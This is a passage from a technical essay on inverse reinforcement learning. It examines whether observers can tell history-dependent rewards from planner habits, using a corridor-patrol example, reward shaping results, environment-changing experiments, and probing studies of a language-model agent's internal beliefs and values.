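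With such a code, simplicity does favor a state-based reward for stationary behavior, and this preference grows with the size of the environment. But the size of the preference comes from the code's format, and the preference also delays the recognition of real memory. If an agent in the large building alternates at a single junction and is otherwise predictable, the two-node machine must predict more than 3,000 turns correctly before it becomes the shorter explanation. Enough observed behavior will still favor the right machine, as long as the code can express it.

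Restricted codes can also rule out some of the degenerate explanations that an unknown planner allows, as they did for the agent that always heads for room 700 in a building with 1,024 rooms. Suppose that agent now goes back and forth between rooms 700 and 12 by the shortest routes. Explaining this with zero reward requires a planner that follows a fixed routine, and listing an exit for every room and each of the two destinations takes 2,048 bits. A history-dependent reward needs only 10 bits to identify each of the two rooms, plus a rule that the reward alternates between them. If the code has a short description for optimal planning, zero reward is a much worse explanation.

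A state-based reward can still explain the behavior well. Suppose the agent always values both rooms, but its planner ignores whichever room it reached last. Naming the rooms again takes about 20 bits, and the planner needs a rule for losing interest. The observer's code may include that rule as a common feature of planners, leave it out, or give it a long description. If the description is short, the two explanations are about equally simple. The observer must judge whether losing interest is part of what the agent wants or a bias in how it pursues what it wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann think observation cannot supply this kind of judgment.

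### What new environments change

Two explanations that fit the same behavior may predict different behavior elsewhere. Armstrong and Mindermann use this to distinguish their problem from more familiar ambiguities. Multiplying a reward by a positive number is harmless because it leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer sees optimal behavior in environments with every possible kind of transition. But observing more environments does not necessarily help if the agent's planner is unknown. The observer can treat the environment as part of the state, so that the policy π covers every environment. The bounds for an unknown planner then apply to this larger policy.

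The corridor example shows how knowing more about the planner helps the observer. Suppose someone lengthens the passage to B, so that a round trip takes four steps instead of two. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for entering either room, and alternates only to break ties, should now always choose A. An agent with the two-node reward should keep patrolling, because a repeated visit to A earns no reward. If the observed agent keeps patrolling, tie-breaking can't explain its behavior, but a planner whose habit overrides its reward would still fit the behavior in both corridors.

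For stationary behavior and an optimal planner, a new environment can separate R₁ from R₂. Suppose the penalties apply to entering B, and the agent has never entered it. The agent then has to choose between two doors. Behind the left door, it must enter B once. Behind the right door, there is a 40% chance that it must enter B twice, two steps apart, and a 60% chance that it avoids B altogether. With γ = 0.9 and the first entry equally soon behind either door, the expected penalties are:

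| Reward | Left door | Right door | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| R₁, always −1 | 1 | 0.4 × (1 + 0.81) = 0.72 | Right |
| R₂, −1 and then −2 | 1 | 0.4 × (1 + 1.62) = 1.05 | Left |

The original environment could never reveal this difference because an optimal agent there never enters B. Murjani and Patel give a similar example for environments, using a maze with two actions, "wait" and "run". In one model, the maze stores a cue from the first step and reveals it when the agent runs. In the other, the maze has no memory. An agent that always waits reaches both of the first model's memory states, yet its data never favor either model. Running once after the cue could distinguish them. Visiting every state is therefore not enough to tell the models apart if the agent never takes the action whose outcome depends on memory.

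Shaped rewards are harder to detect. The classical theorem on potential shaping, which Bahrpeyma (2026) reviews in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, holds for any transition probabilities, and so does its extension to history-dependent potentials, provided that the condition on final potentials holds. A state-based reward and its shaped version therefore predict the same optimal behavior in every such environment.

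*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves a converse: for certain patterns of possible transitions, bounded potential shaping is the only addition to the reward that preserves the optimal policies for every original reward and every set of transition probabilities. Applied to augmented states, this suggests that any other history-dependent addition would change the optimal policies in some environment, at least for some underlying reward.

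Cao and colleagues prove the more optimistic result that policies from two environments can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if the agents have the same reward and entropy bonuses and the environments have sufficiently different transition probabilities or discount factors. This requires the reward for each state and action to be the same in both environments. Ordinary shaping usually violates this requirement, because its average value for a state and action depends on the probabilities of the next states.

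Even so, the theorem does not cover one kind of history dependence. Suppose an agent gets an extra reward of 1 on every even-numbered step, whatever it does. The same action in the same location then earns different rewards at different times, so the reward is history-dependent unless the state includes the time. If the process never ends, the agent cannot affect how many bonuses it gets or when, so the bonus never changes its choices, and comparing its behavior in two such environments cannot reveal the bonus, however much the environments differ.

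This remaining ambiguity is harmless if the observer only wants to compute an optimal policy, one of the uses that Skalse and Abate consider. But an observer who wants to know whether the agent's reward depends on its past can't find out from any record of its choices, because a state-based reward and its history-dependent shaped version lead to the same choices.

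## Assumptions and measurements that can separate the two

An observer who has watched the patrol in a single corridor cannot tell a reward for alternating from a habit of alternating, and a simplicity prior only favors whichever explanation is shorter in the chosen encoding. Better evidence can come from other environments, limits on the planner, changes to the agent's memory, or inspection of its internal workings.

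### Changing the environment

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set aside ambiguity about the reward function's scale and added constants, which is harmless and cannot be removed by any experiment. The remaining ambiguity arises because a single environment gives the agent too few choices. In one of their mazes, an agent always walks to square x. It may also value square y, but the observer can find this out only by moving the walls so that x is far away and y is close.

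If the observer can set every transition probability, a short series of experiments identifies any state-based reward. The observer first finds the best and worst states by letting the agent choose between pairs of states, with many pairs in each experiment. For every other state, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble that sends it permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The α at which the agent switches between the two gives the state's reward on a scale from the worst to the best. Each experiment halves the uncertainty about all the states at once, so about 27 experiments are enough to measure the rewards of 1,000 states to an accuracy of 1%.

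This method assumes an optimal agent with a state-based reward. The patrolling agent with the two-node reward machine would respond to such experiments as follows:

1. The agent can stay in its current room or move straight to the other one. It always moves, which is optimal under a state-based reward only if A and B are equally rewarding.
2. The agent is in B and can stay there or accept a gamble with a 1% chance of ending up in A for good and a 99% chance of ending up in C for good. It accepts, because staying in B pays nothing more. If A and B are equally rewarding, C must be at least as rewarding as they are.
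3. The agent has come from B to C and can stay in C for good or move to A for good. It moves to A, so A must be at least as rewarding as C.

All three locations must then have the same reward. The only state-based explanation left is that the agent is indifferent among them and breaks ties in a way that happens to look like a preference for alternating.

Changes to the layout can test such explanations too. The longer passage to B tests whether the agent is only breaking ties, and a direct door between A and B tests whether it is following a fixed routine:

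| Explanation of the patrol | Longer passage to B | Direct door between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for entering the room not visited last | Keeps alternating | Uses the door |
| Equal reward for both rooms, with ties broken by alternating | Visits only A | Uses the door |
| Fixed routine of returning to C and then turning to the other room | Keeps alternating | Ignores the door |

An agent rewarded for alternating can earn 1 at every step by going back and forth through the door. With γ = 0.9, using the door has a value of 10 and going back to C has a value of 9, so a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 5 uses the door 99.3% of the time. But a more flexible habit, such as "after one room, take the quickest way to the other", matches the reward for alternating in both layouts. New environments therefore separate the explanations only if the observer limits what counts as a habit.

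A reward could also change with time instead of depending on the last room. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) applies a simplicity prior to such rewards by finding the one with the fewest changes that reproduces a given policy. For the patrol, an unchanging reward gives the same odds at C on every visit except possibly the last one before a change, so it can reproduce at most two turns. A patrol of 100 turns therefore needs at least 49 changes, whereas the reward machine stays the same size. The observer can test this explanation by holding the agent in A for two extra steps. When the agent gets back to C, it will favor A again if its reward changes with time, and B if its reward depends on the last room.

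Real experiments usually offer only a few environments, and demonstrations are hard to collect. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let a learner choose which environment to watch the agent in next. After trying each environment, the learner picks the one that should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. It learned equally transferable rewards from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations the comparison methods needed. The method assumes that the observer knows how random the agent's choices are and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For the patrol, the observer would need separate features for entering a new room and for repeating the last one. The reward would be state-based if both features had the same weight.

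Skalse and Abate prove that, under the standard planner models, no method can guarantee that a reward inferred from one environment leads to the right behavior under arbitrary new transition probabilities. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, respond by averaging over a bounded set of rewards that fit the observed behavior and planning with the average. They also show that a common "uninformative" prior, which spreads probability evenly over all rewards between −1 and 1, makes some policies more likely than others before the observer sees any data. Averaging gives the observer a reasonable policy for a new environment, but it doesn't reveal which explanation is true.

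### Limiting the planner

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes making an assumed planner more realistic by adding known biases by hand or by learning the planner from data. A known bias can also help the observer infer the reward. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person walks away from a hole whatever they want, so their choice reveals nothing about their reward. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so their choice shows where that reward is.

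A limit on memory helps only if it applies specifically to the planner. The patrol needs one bit of memory under every explanation, so learning that the agent can store only one bit rules out none of them. An observer who knows that the planner stores nothing can conclude that the bit belongs to the reward.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner. In 14 × 14 grids, they simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator, including shortsighted, overconfident and underconfident ones, with and without random mistakes. A neural network served as the planner, taking a grid and a reward as input and producing a policy. They assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments. They also had to assume either that the observer knows the reward in some tasks or that the demonstrator is close to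 optimal. To use the near-optimality assumption, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

They measured success by planning optimally with the inferred reward and calculating what share of the maximum true reward this earned:

| Method | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% |
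| Assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and reward together, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and reward together, without that start | 2.6% |

Learning the planner was better on average than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network was a poor substitute for exact planning. With an optimal demonstrator, exact planning yielded 98.1% of the maximum reward, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning biases.

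The method that started without a near-optimal planner inferred an almost useless reward, but it predicted behavior better than the version that started near optimal. In new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions correctly 72.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the other version. This is the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described, and testing in new environments did not expose it.

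These simulated rewards all depended only on the current location, so the experiment did not test for history dependence. But its use of tasks with known rewards suits the patrol well. Suppose the observer can give the agent a task with a reward of 1 for entering A and 0 otherwise. The agent may also have a habit that adds η to the log odds of turning to the room it did not visit last. The log odds of turning to A are then β + η after a visit to B and β − η after a visit to A. Their average gives β, and half their difference gives η.

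In the original patrol, the log odds of turning to the other room are 5. Subtracting the habit leaves the part that the reward has to explain:

| Turns to A in the known task, after B / after A | β | Habit η | Left for the reward in the patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.3% / 99.3% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 99.94% / 92.4% | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 99.995% / 50% | 5 | 5 | 0 |

All the memory is in the reward in the top row and in the planner in the bottom row. The test settles a question that behavior in the original corridor left open, but it depends on the assumption that the habit is equally strong in both tasks. Shah and colleagues call this kind of assumption strong, because people may have different biases in different tasks.

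### The cost of a wrong planner

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the assumed planner is slightly wrong. They compare rewards by how they rank policies, on a scale from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for opposite rankings. A wrong β causes no error on this scale, because it only rescales the reward. Any mistake in the discount factor or transition probabilities, however small, can lead to an error of at least 0.5.

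In the corridor, for example, suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.90 gets 1 for entering A and always goes there. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.89 may infer a reward of 179 for entering A, −200 for leaving it, and 0 for everything else. With the observer's discount factor, a round trip to A is worth 179 − 0.89 × 200 = 1, so this reward explains the behavior perfectly. With the correct factor of 0.90, the trip is worth 179 − 0.90 × 200 = −1, so an agent planning with this reward would avoid A.

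A prior that favors small numbers would make this reward unlikely. Skalse and Abate also suggest that restricting the set of possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, if the true reward stays in the set.

Small errors in the observed behavior can be just as harmful. With β = 5, an agent that gets 0.001 for entering A turns to A about 50.1% of the time, and one that gets 0.001 for entering B turns to A about 49.9% of the time, so opposite rewards produce almost identical policies. Skalse and Abate prove that every planner model in which behavior changes continuously with the reward is vulnerable to such errors. These results are worst cases, and a strict patrol is far from the nearly random behavior in this example. But even with a strict patrol, an observer who omits a habit of alternating from the planner will attribute it to the reward.

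### Changing the agent's memory

Suppose the agent has just come from A to C, and the observer changes its record of the last room from "A last" to "B last". If this record controls the turn, the agent goes back to A. If the agent still goes to B, it must have another copy of the information or another cue, such as a scent in the corridor.

This experiment locates the memory that controls the turn, but it doesn't show what the agent values. A reward for alternating, a habit of breaking ties and a fixed routine would all depend on the same memory, so changing it reverses the turn in every case. Erasing it doesn't separate them either, because an agent rewarded for alternating would have to guess which room is new, and an agent with a tie-breaking habit might also turn at random.

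Offering the agent a choice about its memory is more informative. While the agent stands at C after visiting A, the observer offers to change its record to "B last". The agent knows that this would make it turn the wrong way. If it is rewarded for actually alternating, accepting is worth 4.26 and refusing is worth 5.26, so with β = 5 it refuses 99.3% of the time. An agent that likes both rooms equally loses nothing by accepting, so it should accept half the time. An agent that is rewarded whenever its record indicates a new room, whether or not the record is true, should also accept half the time.

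Another test erases the record and adds a lever that sends the agent to whichever room it did not visit last. For an agent rewarded for alternating, the lever is worth 5.26 and guessing is worth 4.76. It should pull the lever about 86% of the time, whereas an agent that likes both rooms equally should choose each of the three options a third of the time. These tests give evidence about value because the agent has to choose based on how its choice affects later turns. They still rely on assuming a limited planner, since a habit of protecting the record or pulling the lever would produce the same choices.

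An experiment on a language model comes close to falsifying a record. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, as it moved through a grid one step at a time, writing out its reasoning before each move. The researchers took the description of one situation, added part of the model's reasoning from another in which it had chosen a different move, and made it choose immediately. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave the move that matched the borrowed reasoning an average probability of 60–67%, depending on where the researchers cut the text, and the move it had originally chosen in the described situation 13–17%.

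Editing the model's internal activations had much less effect. Pushing them in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same as a random push of equal size. Replacing the whole internal state over the last 12 words or word fragments of reasoning worked in 20.8% of cases at best. Okcu and colleagues caution that a failed edit does not prove the model isn't using the information. Likewise, if changing one record has no effect on the patrol, the observer may have edited the wrong place.

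### Reading beliefs, plans and preferences from inside the agent

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, doubt that experiments like Amin and Singh's can identify the goals of language-model agents, because these agents are unlikely to plan optimally or generalize perfectly to new environments. They therefore combined behavioral tests with probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. They tested GPT-OSS-20B in grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, with a text map that showed the positions of the agent, the walls and the goal.

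One probe reconstructed this map from the activations. It identified about 70% of cells correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal within two steps of their true positions. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real map, 57.9% were optimal on the reconstructed one, so many apparent failures to pursue the goal may come from the agent's inaccurate picture of the grid.

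Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 66.5% of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 41.5% before. Longer plans were harder to predict, and the best result for five moves in a row was 7.3%, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

In the behavioral tests, the agent also tended to move towards keys it did not need. When a grid contained a key but no door, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. A state-based reward for reaching the key could describe this behavior, so it is not evidence of history dependence.

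Okcu and colleagues tried to measure preferences more directly in a 9 × 9 grid with a key and a locked door. From 3,194 decisions, they fitted a value for each state as a weighted sum of the model's activations, assuming that the agent prefers moves that lead to higher-value states. These values predicted 29.2% of moves in new states using activations from before the reasoning and 45.2% using activations from after it, compared with 25% for guessing. They then measured how much inferred value the agent lost by not choosing the best move given its decoded beliefs. This loss fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, even though the agent's position became harder to decode.

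Neither study tests for history-dependent preferences. Arghal and colleagues chose fully visible grids partly to exclude memory as a factor. In Okcu and colleagues' experiment, the model sees the current grid and whether it holds the key, but no earlier states or moves. Because holding the key is part of the current state, even a reward for reaching the door with the key is state-based. Their method also assigns values only to states, so it could not have found a preference that depends on anything else.

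A similar experiment on the patrol could give the model a list of its previous moves. The experimenter would carry the agent from C into A, so that it has no choice to make, and look for an internal estimate of value just before it enters. For an agent rewarded for alternating, entering A is worth 5.26 if it last visited B and 4.26 if it last visited A. For an agent that likes both rooms equally, the last room doesn't change the value of entering A. Finding only the last room in the model's activations would not be enough, because an agent that alternates out of habit also needs that information.

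This kind of measurement could in principle separate even rewards that lead to identical choices. The agent that always goes to A may have a state-based reward or the shaped version that depends on the last room. Going from C to A is always worth 5.26 under the state-based reward, but only 4.26 after a visit to B under the shaped one. An observer could detect the difference if the agent computes these values and a probe can read them on a consistent scale. But an agent that stores only the difference between its options would show a value of 1 under both rewards, so the probe could not tell them apart.
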